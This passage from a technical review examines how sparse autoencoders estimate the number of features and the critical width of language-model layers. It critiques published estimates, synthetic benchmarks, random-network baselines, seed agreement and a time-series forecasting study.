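- The text reports an L0 of about 7,400 for layer 8, while the table of results has 234.9. With 7,400, the critical width would be about 10,600.
- The text describes 15–40% of latents as dead at layers 12 and 16, but the counts of live latents imply 13% and 11%.
- Sarkar and Deka state that one feature fits per dimension when every feature is always active. Their formula gives infinity in that case, and never gives less than 2.7 for any p.

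The third error matters little at p = 0.0076, but the first is more serious because Sarkar and Deka cite the agreement between the three layers as evidence that the critical width is a property of the whole model.

### Why the estimate is circular

Since p is L0 divided by the number of live latents, the whole calculation reduces to

critical width = L0 × ln(live latents / L0).

Whoever trains the autoencoder influences both numbers. With the 28,665 latents of layer 12, the estimate changes with L0 as follows:

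| L0 | Estimated critical width |
|---|---|
| 50 | 318 |
| 100 | 566 |
| 208 | 1,024 |
| 218 | 1,065 |
| 400 | 1,709 |

An L0 of 50, which is common in published autoencoders, would have made the critical width less than a third of the model's width. The two widths would have been equal at an L0 of 208.

Sarkar and Deka set the strength of the sparsity penalty rather than L0 itself, but the resulting L0 still isn't a measurement of the model. Doubling every activation would quadruple the squared reconstruction error but only double the penalty, so the autoencoder would tend to use more latents even though the features were the same. They also used the same penalty strength and dictionary size for all three layers, so some agreement between the layers is expected.

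Dictionary size has a weaker effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. If L0 stayed at 218, the critical width would be 835 with 10,000 live latents and 1,840 with a million. If all the latents were live, the Gemma Scope 2 settings would give estimates for the same layer ranging from 74 (16,000 latents and an L0 of 10) to 1,321 (a million latents and an L0 of 150).

The number of live latents depends on the cutoff too. In one autoencoder from *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), 99.3% of the latents fired at least once in a million tokens, but only 24.6% met a stricter usage threshold. Counting only a quarter of the live latents in Pythia would lower the estimate from 1,065 to about 760.

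Even with a sensible cutoff, many latents may represent a single feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that occupy several dimensions, such as a circle. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents can all approximate the same circle, with each latent covering an arc, and more latents give a closer fit. Counting latents would give 4, 8 or 24 features instead of one. If using more latents on common features reduces the loss enough, the autoencoder may do that instead of learning rare ones. The count could then be too high for common features and omit rare ones.

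### Two tests of the formula

Sarkar and Deka tested their formula on the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, where n and p are known. They used 10, 20 or 40 features, four values of p from 0.2 to 0.01, and original networks with 3 to 10 dimensions. For each of the 48 combinations, they trained narrower networks and compared their final loss with the formula's prediction. The correlation between the two was 0.93. A version of the formula that allowed only one feature per dimension did much worse.

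They also report a "MAPE" of 93.9% as a measure of accuracy. MAPE normally stands for mean absolute percentage error, in which case the predictions would be off by 94% on average. They probably mean 100% minus that error.

The formula can't be right for the sparsest settings in this test. With ten features and p = 0.01, it gives a critical width of 0.46, which implies that one dimension can hold all ten. But one dimension has only two directions, positive and negative, and this network's readout can't separate two features that push the activation the same way. The compressed-sensing formula assumes large n and k, and here k is 0.1, so it is surprising that Sarkar and Deka report their highest accuracy at p = 0.01.

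Their second test used distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". They trained students of five widths, all with the same number of layers, to imitate Pythia-410M. They defined a feature's importance as the average square of its latent's value, and predicted each student's loss by adding up the importance of the features it had no room for. They multiplied these predictions by 8.97, a factor they chose to fit the results.

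| Student width | Features that don't fit | Predicted loss from missing features | Observed loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 0.713 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 0.359 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.100 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.014 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.001 | 0.586 |

The student of width 1,024 is as wide as its teacher, yet its loss is 0.586. Sarkar and Deka treat this loss as a baseline independent of width. When they also fitted the baseline, the formula explained 99.3% of the variance in the five losses. Without a baseline, it predicted the losses less accurately than their average did.

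The formula predicts the differences in loss between narrow students fairly well. From width 256 to 512, for example, it predicts a fall of 0.26, and the observed fall is 0.28. But from 768 to 1,024, near the supposed critical width, the observed fall is 0.066, five times the prediction.

We can't infer much about the cause from five points. The narrowest student has 18 million parameters and the widest has 405 million, so we would expect the wider students to do better under almost any theory. Sarkar and Deka also fitted a simple power law in the width, which uses no information from the autoencoder. The power law accounted for 99.8% of the variance and put the baseline at 0.13 instead of 0.586.

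They also checked whether the students had lost recognisable concepts. Linear probes for six properties, such as French text and legal text, were about as accurate on the width-128 student as on the teacher. Sarkar and Deka infer that the missing features are fine-grained, but they didn't check whether any individual feature was missing.

### An entropy-based count

A count of live latents gives a latent that fires once in 50,000 tokens the same weight as one that fires constantly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight latents by how much the autoencoder uses them. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives each latent a share qᵢ. The effective number of features is then

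e^H, where H = −(the sum of qᵢ ln qᵢ over all latents).

H is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares count as 4 features. If one latent has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues treat a count above the layer's width as a sign of superposition.

In a test of the measure on 100 toy networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, counts from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with counts from the true feature directions. This supports using the measure to rank networks, though the correlation could be this high even if every count were too high by the same factor.

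Small transformers that sort or reverse sequences provide better evidence that the measure's absolute values can be meaningful. The measure gave 10 features for sorting and 12 for reversal. When Bereska and colleagues compressed these networks, performance broke down once the width fell below the feature count. They suggest that these networks couldn't use superposition because their features are active on most inputs.

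The measure still depends on the autoencoder's settings. On networks with 64 neurons, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising at every size tested if the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks analysed with the same settings.

In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active, and the entropy-based count was 5,600. (The paper elsewhere gives a peak of 10,000 for what seems to be the same layer.) The entropy measure gives rare features very little weight, but the critical width is the width needed to represent every feature, including the rare ones. The entropy-based count therefore isn't necessarily a better value of n in the critical-width formula, even though it is lower.

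### Estimating k

Because the critical width depends mainly on k, a better way to choose L0 would be useful. One option is Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's projection test, which indicated an L0 of about 200 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They found that the average cosine similarity between decoder directions works about as well.

Both measures take a lot of computing because each candidate L0 needs its own autoencoder. In their main experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, with three random seeds per L0. The result can also be ambiguous. Llama-3.2-1B had a clear minimum, but one layer of Gemma-2-2B had a long, shallow one, so they looked for the point just before the projections rose steeply.

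Some independent evidence supports matching L0 to k. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether separate training runs learn the same features, includes an experiment in which exactly 8 artificial features were active on every input. Recovery was best when the autoencoder also used 8 latents per input.

If k is about 200 in Gemma-2-2B, the critical width is 1,020 for 32,768 features and 1,703 for a million. Both are below the model's width of 2,304. The layer would need about 20 million features before k ln(n/k) reached its width. If we raise the multiplier by a third, as the trained toy networks suggest, that number falls to about 1.2 million. A rough value of n is therefore enough to estimate the critical width, but a small error in the formula causes a large error if we use the width to estimate n.

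A method that needs less compute would estimate k separately for each input. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, start from the length of the activation vector. If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length of the activation equals the sum of the squared feature values. Their autoencoder sets the number of active latents for each input by matching these two quantities, so researchers don't have to choose L0.

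The length alone doesn't determine k, since one feature with value 10 and a hundred with value 1 give the same length. The method also requires nearly perpendicular directions. Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but it is useful only if the coherence is below about one divided by the number of latents. For 32,768 latents in 1,024 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that the coherence is at least about a thousand times that limit. Typical errors should be far smaller than the worst-case bound, unless features that occur together have overlapping directions.

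*AdaptiveK* (2025) also varies the number of active latents, based on the text's predicted complexity. It allowed 294 for one complex passage. The researchers choose how to convert complexity into a number of latents, so that number doesn't measure k. But if k does vary with complexity, its average isn't enough to predict the critical width, because more variation around the same average raised that width in Guo and colleagues' toy networks.

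### Token frequencies

We can estimate feature frequencies without an autoencoder by counting tokens in the training data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treat each token as a feature, so n is the model's vocabulary size. They counted a million tokens for each combination of four tokenizers and four collections of text. In every case the frequencies roughly followed a power law with an exponent near 1, so the tenth most common token is about a tenth as frequent as the most common one.

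They used toy networks to work out how the loss should fall as the width m grows. If a network represents only the most common features, without overlap, how fast the loss falls depends on the feature frequencies, and with a frequency exponent near 1 it should hardly fall. If the network represents every feature, the loss should fall roughly as 1/m, as it did in Guo and colleagues' wider networks. In toy networks with 10,240 features and strong superposition, the loss scaled as m raised to a power between −0.89 and −1.01 for three very different frequency distributions.

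Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as

loss = C/mᵃ + a constant,

with the same C and a for every model and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06. They also found that every token had a direction of substantial length in the models' output layers, and that the average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m.

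This is good evidence that language models superpose their tokens, since a vocabulary of 50,000 can't fit in a few thousand perpendicular directions. The exponent is weaker evidence that superposition causes the fall in loss, because wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted exponent may partly reflect depth. The exponent also doesn't help us estimate n or k, because in the toy networks it stayed near 1 for different values of k and for many frequency distributions.

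Treating tokens as features also leaves out most of what a dictionary is supposed to find, such as whether the text is in French, a grammatical role, or a topic that runs through a paragraph. A model needs different features for the word "bank" in different contexts, even though the token is the same. The vocabulary size is a design choice, much like dictionary size.

The most serious problem for our purposes is that k = 1, because each position in a text contains exactly one token. For Pythia's vocabulary of 50,304, k ln(n/k) is about 11, compared with 1,065 from the autoencoder. The formula isn't accurate for such a small k, but the hundredfold difference shows how much the result depends on what we count as a feature.

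### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. Points along a curved wire in a room have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of 1. The raw size of the input is a poor guide to the number of features, and intrinsic dimension looks like a natural replacement.

The intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations, if it predicts anything, is more likely to predict k, the number of features active on each input, than n, the total number of features. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on each input with continuously varying values. Each activation then lies in a 50-dimensional plane spanned by its active features, whatever the total number of features. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) proves a related result for a different kind of autoencoder, in which the number of active latent dimensions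 at the lowest loss matches the dimension of the surface on which the data lie.

This would be difficult to measure in a language model because we would need many activations with the same set of active features, and there are so many possible sets that most may never repeat. Features that are only on or off would add nothing to the local dimension. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the intrinsic dimension of real data is normally unknown, so researchers usually choose the size of an autoencoder by trial and error.

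Bereska and colleagues see a similarity between their feature counts and intrinsic dimension. In Pythia-70M, the counts rise in the early layers and then fall, as earlier studies found for the intrinsic dimension of other networks. This comparison does not test whether intrinsic dimension predicts how well a dictionary will recover features.

### What we can know before training the model

| Quantity | When it is available | What using it presupposes |
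|---|---|---|
| Layer width | Before training the model | Nothing, because the designers choose it |
| Vocabulary size and token frequencies | Before training the model | Each token is one feature |
| Frequencies of labelled concepts | Before training the model | The model will represent each concept as one feature |
| Intrinsic dimension of the input | Before training the model | The model's activations have a similar structure |
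| Loss at several widths | After training several models, which can be small | Language models follow the toy networks' relation between loss and width |
| L0 and live latents | After training the model and a dictionary | Each latent is one feature, and L0 equals k |
| Entropy-based count | After training the model and a dictionary | Heavily used latents matter most |
| L0 with the cleanest dictionary | After training the model and several dictionaries | The cleanest dictionary has an L0 equal to k |

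Training choices also affect what the model represents, so statistics of the data alone aren't enough to predict recovery. Liu and colleagues could switch their toy networks between weak and strong superposition on the same data by changing weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly turns off neurons during training, reduced their feature count by up to half.

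Smaller models trained on the same data may be the most promising source of advance information about a large model. Guo and colleagues suggest inferring the statistics of language from the relation between width and loss. In their toy networks, the loss starts to fall faster with width at the critical width, so a similar bend in language models would let us estimate k ln(n/k). This would narrow down k, the number of active features, much better than n, the total number. For example, a bend at a width of 1,065 would fit 28,665 features with 218 active, or a million features with 118 active.

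## Checking whether the learned features are real

Researchers can check feature recovery directly only on artificial data, where they know the true directions. For trained language models, they rely on indirect checks, and a wrong dictionary can score well on most of them.

### Synthetic data with 3,200 features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature activated independently, with about 20 active on each input. In one version of the data, every feature had the same frequency, p = 0.00625. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs down to three inputs in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with the ideal settings of 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

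They then looked for the dictionary direction closest to each true feature direction. The only cut-off they state for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.8. In 100 dimensions, a similarity that high practically never happens by chance, but it still allows for errors, because a dictionary direction with a component of 0.8 along a feature can have a component of 0.6 along something else.

With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and matryoshka autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9%. The other three recovered even fewer features than before, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

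A wrong dictionary can explain this much of the variance because the autoencoder can use a different 20 of its 3,200 directions for every input. Any fixed set of 20 perpendicular directions would explain about 20% of the variance here.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. They didn't test this explanation. It is a little surprising, because BatchTopK should suit the data better. The true number of active features varies from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK can also vary its number of active latents.

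The result for unequal frequencies is less bad than it sounds, because the most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all feature activations and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An autoencoder that learned exactly the most common 43% would cover about 99% of activations, but it would miss any rarer feature someone was looking for.

The test is also very hard. With n = 3,200 and k = 20, k ln(n/k) is 102, so a layer of 100 dimensions is borderline even for sparse optimization that is given the true directions. A linear map and threshold would need about 840 dimensions to identify every active feature. TopK found the equally common features anyway, so training can sometimes learn directions even when an encoder can't read their values reliably.

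An earlier test, run in 2022 by the AI safety company Conjecture, was much more encouraging. Its data had only twice as many features as dimensions, though the features were correlated and differed in frequency. A simple ReLU autoencoder recovered nearly all of them with dictionaries one to eight times the true number of features. The sparsity penalty had to fall within a range that spanned almost a factor of ten and was higher for larger dictionaries.

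### A more realistic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* imitates more of what researchers expect to find in a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. The most common features are active on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Two thirds of the features are arranged in hierarchies. For example, a "golden retriever" feature can be active only when the "dog" feature is, and never at the same time as another breed. Features are also mildly correlated. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that dictionaries for language models are always smaller than the true number of features.

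The benchmark scores directions and activations separately. For directions, it pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities. For activations, it uses the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). A perfect F1 is 1.

Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, making roughly one mistake per input across all of them. Linear probes can therefore read those features, and the autoencoders' lower score comes from what they learned, including the hedging that a small dictionary encourages.

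Matching pursuit reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly. As the researchers reduced the width from 1,536 to 256, its explained variance rose while its recovery got worse. A more powerful encoder can apparently use accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild an activation from the wrong latents. The better reconstructions that Vompa obtained with matching pursuit on real models may therefore not mean that it learned better features.

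Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of autoencoder on this benchmark. TopK again did best, with an average similarity of 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at an L0 of 100. Matryoshka autoencoders did worst, with 0.31 and 0.38, although they ranked first in the benchmark's own experiments, which didn't include plain TopK. The two groups trained their autoencoders differently, which may explain why Matryoshka's ranking changed. Every type scored higher at an L0 of 100 than at 20, even though 20 is closer to the true average of 34. This is consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that an L0 that is too low is more harmful than one that is too high.

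### Which statistics explain the failures

Frequency best explains which features an autoencoder finds. In Korznikov and colleagues' data with unequal frequencies, the recovered features were almost exactly the most common ones. But unequal frequencies can't fully explain why autoencoders miss features, because three types also failed when all features were equally common and had no correlations or hierarchy.

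Crowding is the likeliest cause there. The table compares the typical interference between random directions, √(k/m), in three cases.

| Data | n | m | k | √(k/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, if k is about 200 | Unknown | 2,304 | 200 | 0.29 |

If the estimate of k for Gemma is roughly right, a real layer is less crowded than the harder synthetic test and somewhat more crowded than the easier one. But the estimate came from autoencoders, so this comparison is only suggestive.

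The number of features matters less than the width. In *SynthSAEBench*, each feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15. The researchers estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have a similar average. This comparison covers only the overlaps between directions, so it doesn't show that the number of active features is realistic.

Stronger correlations had a small effect in *SynthSAEBench*. They raised explained variance for most autoencoders, slightly lowered F1, and had mixed effects on directions. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's small tests, correlation alone spoiled the dictionary when L0 was too low. The effect of correlation may be harder to see in *SynthSAEBench* because superposition and the family trees already cause many errors.

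The evidence on hierarchy is weaker. Making the hierarchy deeper didn't change the ranking of the autoencoders, but this doesn't show how much better they would do with no hierarchy. Variation in a feature's strength had opposite effects on the two scores, because it made directions easier to learn but weak activations harder to distinguish from interference.

None of these statistics explains why TopK recovered 99.9% of the equally common features and BatchTopK 0.1%, since the data were the same. A forecast must also account for the type of autoencoder, and the reversed rankings for matryoshka autoencoders suggest that even this isn't enough.

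### Whether benchmark scores track recovery

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for autoencoders trained on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked several of these tests against known features. He trained 35 autoencoders on the *SynthSAEBench* data, scored them on synthetic versions of the tests, and compared the resulting rankings with how well each autoencoder recovered the true features. He also included a perfect dictionary containing the 4,096 most common true features and their exact values.

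Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can identify a labelled concept. For concepts involving features that the dictionary had room for, probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with how well the dictionary recovered the true directions. In the easiest version, which used 16 latents, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A very high score therefore doesn't show that the directions are right, though a low score is a bad sign.

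Two other tests did much worse. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents associated with one class and checks whether predictions for other classes stay the same. At its standard setting of ten latents, its score had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery. Spurious correlation removal uses latents to remove a bias from a classifier. Its score had a correlation with recovery of 0.65 with ten latents and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten latents, it ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, when Chanin removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training progressed.

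Small differences between autoencoders are especially hard to measure. Chanin trained four similar matryoshka autoencoders with three random seeds each, and on many of the tests a different autoencoder scored best with each seed.

These conclusions depend on how closely the synthetic data resemble a language model. Across variants of the data, the correlation for spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting, ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin also couldn't check tests that rely on the meaning of text, such as automated interpretability, because the synthetic features don't mean anything.

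### Chess and Othello

Board games are a compromise between synthetic data and language. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers of width 512 trained to predict the next move from lists of moves, one on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Neither network was given the board, but linear probes can read the position of almost every piece from the activations.

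In chess and Othello, the properties to look for are facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of them (64 squares × 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128 (64 squares × 2 colours). Coverage is the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction is less strict. It marks a property as present if any latent that is at least 95% precise for that property fires.

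| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best results from more than 500 autoencoders for each game. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage, so the dictionaries contain most of the information about the board but rarely have one latent per property. A latent might fire for a knight on f3 only in a particular arrangement of pieces, and several such latents together could identify most positions with a knight on f3.

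The Othello coverage is less impressive than it looks, because a latent that fired on every input would score an F1 of roughly 0.4. An average position has about 34 discs, so about a quarter of the 128 properties are true at once. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties are true at once, so such a latent would score below 0.1, which makes a coverage of 0.48 more impressive.

The Othello result is better explained by the properties not being sparse than by a lack of space. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionaries for an Othello network of width 128 had far more active latents than those for language models, with an L0 close to 128 in some late layers. The properties are also correlated, because neighbouring squares tend to change together. Lack of space is an unlikely explanation because 128 properties would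 fit into 512 dimensions without overlap.

If a latent matches a property in the trained network and nothing similar appears in the random one, the dictionary has probably found something the network learned. Low coverage is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the properties. A probe can add up several features to predict a knight on f3, so its success doesn't prove that the network has a single feature for that property. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that autoencoders reveal the network's features more reliably than probes, which mainly find whatever helps with classification.

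Latents can also be useful without matching named properties. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tried to detect illegal Othello moves from the size of the change in activations between moves. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one 68% of the time with raw activations and 75% of the time with latents from the best of eight autoencoders.

### Random baselines

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. In one baseline, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In another, the encoder directions are frozen and the decoder learns. In a third, the decoder is "soft-frozen", so its directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

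The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing uses a single latent to identify a concept, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing its other answers about Paris.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
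|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had one language model describe what activates each latent and another use the description to predict when the latent fires. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

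If an autoencoder with one part frozen during training scores as well as a fully trained one, the score is not evidence either way about whether training found the right directions. If the fully trained autoencoder scores clearly better, its version of that part has learned something useful, but what it learned could still be a mixture of features.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. No single baseline does well on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better than the frozen variants in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three seeds each.

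The baselines are also only partly random, because half of each autoencoder still learns freely. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder can learn when to fire, which is what the descriptions test. A soft-frozen direction can have a component of 0.6 along a real feature while staying within its limit. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a component of only 0.31. Editing scores fell to 0.68 and probing scores to 0.64, so the directions' freedom to move explains only part of the performance.

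Some of the tests may be too insensitive. Chanin estimated that two single runs of one-latent probing must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, but the gap between the fully trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder is 0.029. In a later layer of Gemma, every variant scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test barely distinguished them.

Korznikov and colleagues also observed that decoder directions change slowly during training. When a JumpReLU autoencoder was 5% of the way through training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. Good reconstruction early in training is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned its directions.

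### Randomly initialised networks

Another control randomises the network and leaves the autoencoder unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this control. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the result as showing that autoencoders find features even in transformers that have learned nothing.

Features found in a random transformer can still be real properties of the input. The transformer gives each word its own vector even without training, so a latent that fires on one word is correctly detecting that word. But the network didn't have to learn this, so a latent or score that looks equally good on a random network isn't evidence about what a trained network learned.

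The control works better when researchers know what to look for, as in the board games. Randomising the weights removed most of the chess coverage and almost all of the reconstruction. Othello coverage fell by only about half, perhaps because the list of moves already shows which squares have discs. If a dictionary passes this test, the input alone can't explain its results, but the dictionary could still mix or split the features the network learned.

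### Agreement between training runs

Conjecture proposed comparing dictionaries with each other, reasoning that there are many wrong dictionaries but only one right one. If two runs with different random seeds learn the same directions, those directions are not accidents of initialisation, but the training objective could still lead both runs to the same mistake.

According to Chanin, Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. The other 70% may still be real. Suppose a model has 100,000 equally useful features, and each dictionary learns a random 30,000 of them. Two dictionaries would then share about 30% of their latents, even though every latent was correct.

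In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied whether more data improves agreement. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each one with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted two latents as shared only if the latents were each other's counterparts in both the encoder and the decoder, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

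| Training tokens | Shared latents, ReLU | Shared latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

These results are for Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction was already very close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so stopping training when reconstruction levelled off would leave a dictionary whose directions were still changing.

The table uses another autoencoder as its reference rather than the network's true features, so it measures convergence, not recovery. The runs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, both latents have the same index, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were different. Since directions change slowly during training, shared starting weights would raise the agreement between runs.

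It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from more data or longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048, which implies about 2,400 optimisation steps for the smallest run and 244,000 for the reference. This contradicts their statement that every run had the same number of steps.

Disagreement between seeds may matter less for groups of latents than for individual ones. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that reappear across seeds. For example, two runs might cover the same plane with different pairs of directions. An interpretation of the plane could then be reliable even though an interpretation of either direction would not be.

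### Changing the dictionary size

If latents correspond to the network's features, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add new ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) rejects this view. A set of latents is canonical if every adequate dictionary contains it. Peng and colleagues' latent for words beginning with "a" does not belong to such a set, because it split as the dictionary grew.

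A latent that still appears in a much larger dictionary is less likely to be a by-product of limited space. If it splits or disappears, at least one of the dictionaries doesn't have a separate latent for every feature, but we can't tell which dictionary better matches the network's features. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for dogs, while a larger one has a separate latent for each breed. If the network represents both "dog" and the breeds, both dictionaries are incomplete.

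Since oversized dictionaries did little harm in Conjecture's toy data, researchers could look for a dictionary size beyond which the latents learned from a real model stop changing. But they would have to retune the sparsity penalty at each size, or the latents might change because of the penalty.

Dictionary size can also matter when the usual measurements show no difference. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on L0 and on preserving the network's predictions, but the larger ones had better coverage and board reconstruction. Without a list of known properties, the researchers would have had no reason to prefer the larger dictionaries.

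## Testing the prediction on models outside language

The theory predicts a lot of superposition in a network whose data contain many rare features, and little where the features are few or active on most inputs. Researchers can test only the first prediction on language models, because text clearly has many features. Other kinds of data vary much more. Researchers have trained dictionaries on models of electricity use, gene activity, images and fluids, and a few have varied the width of networks whose features they chose themselves.

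### A one-layer forecasting transformer

The best candidate for a network without superposition is the forecaster that Yıldırım examined. It is a small version of PatchTST, a transformer that takes the last 336 values of a time series, in overlapping patches of 16, and predicts the next values. On the standard forecasting datasets, simple linear models do about as well as transformers. The linear model FITS, for example, matches PatchTST with roughly 10,000 parameters. Forecasting these datasets therefore seems to require few nonlinear features.

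Yıldırım trained one network for each combination of eight datasets and four forecast lengths, with a single random seed each. Every network had one layer, whereas the published PatchTST has three. The inputs to the sparse autoencoders were the activations of the hidden neurons in the feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each patch separately. This block is twice as wide as the model, so m runs from 32 to 256. The dictionaries had half as many latents as neurons, the same number, or four times as many.

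The main test replaces the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much the forecast error rises. If the neurons hold many superposed features, a larger dictionary should recover more of them and raise the error less. Across the 32 networks, the error increases from the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by an average of only 0.214 percentage points. The table shows five of the 32 networks, along with the error increase from setting the whole layer to zero.

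| Dataset and forecast length | Neurons (m) | Error rise, half-size dictionary | Error rise, fourfold dictionary | Dead latents, fourfold dictionary | Error rise, layer set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 steps | 256 | 3.28% | 2.89% | 4.1% | 131.4% |
| Weather, 96 steps | 128 | 0.42% | 0.23% | 0.2% | 55.2% |
| Traffic, 336 steps | 192 | 2.99% | 1.23% | 65.8% | 12.3% |
| ETTh1, 96 steps | 32 | 0.01% | 0.00% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
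| ETTh2, 336 steps | 32 | −0.94% | −0.93% | 3.1% | −0.9% |

Yıldırım also counted dead latents, reasoning that a network with few features should leave much of an oversized dictionary unused. In a third test, Yıldırım multiplied the ten most active latents by five, which changed the forecasts by an average of 0.031 standard deviations of the series. Yıldırım concludes that competitive forecasting on these datasets does not require superposition.

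### Other readings of the forecasting result

The dead latents don't support this conclusion. Only three of the 32 networks had many of them, and all three were trained on Traffic. In the other 29, at most 7% of the latents were dead. Even the Traffic network in the table had about 263 live latents for 192 neurons, and the networks with 32 neurons had around 120 or more. Counting each live latent as a feature, as Sarkar and Deka did for Pythia, would lead to the conclusion that every network has superposition. Yıldırım argues that the extra latents are functionally inert, because they don't improve the forecasts.

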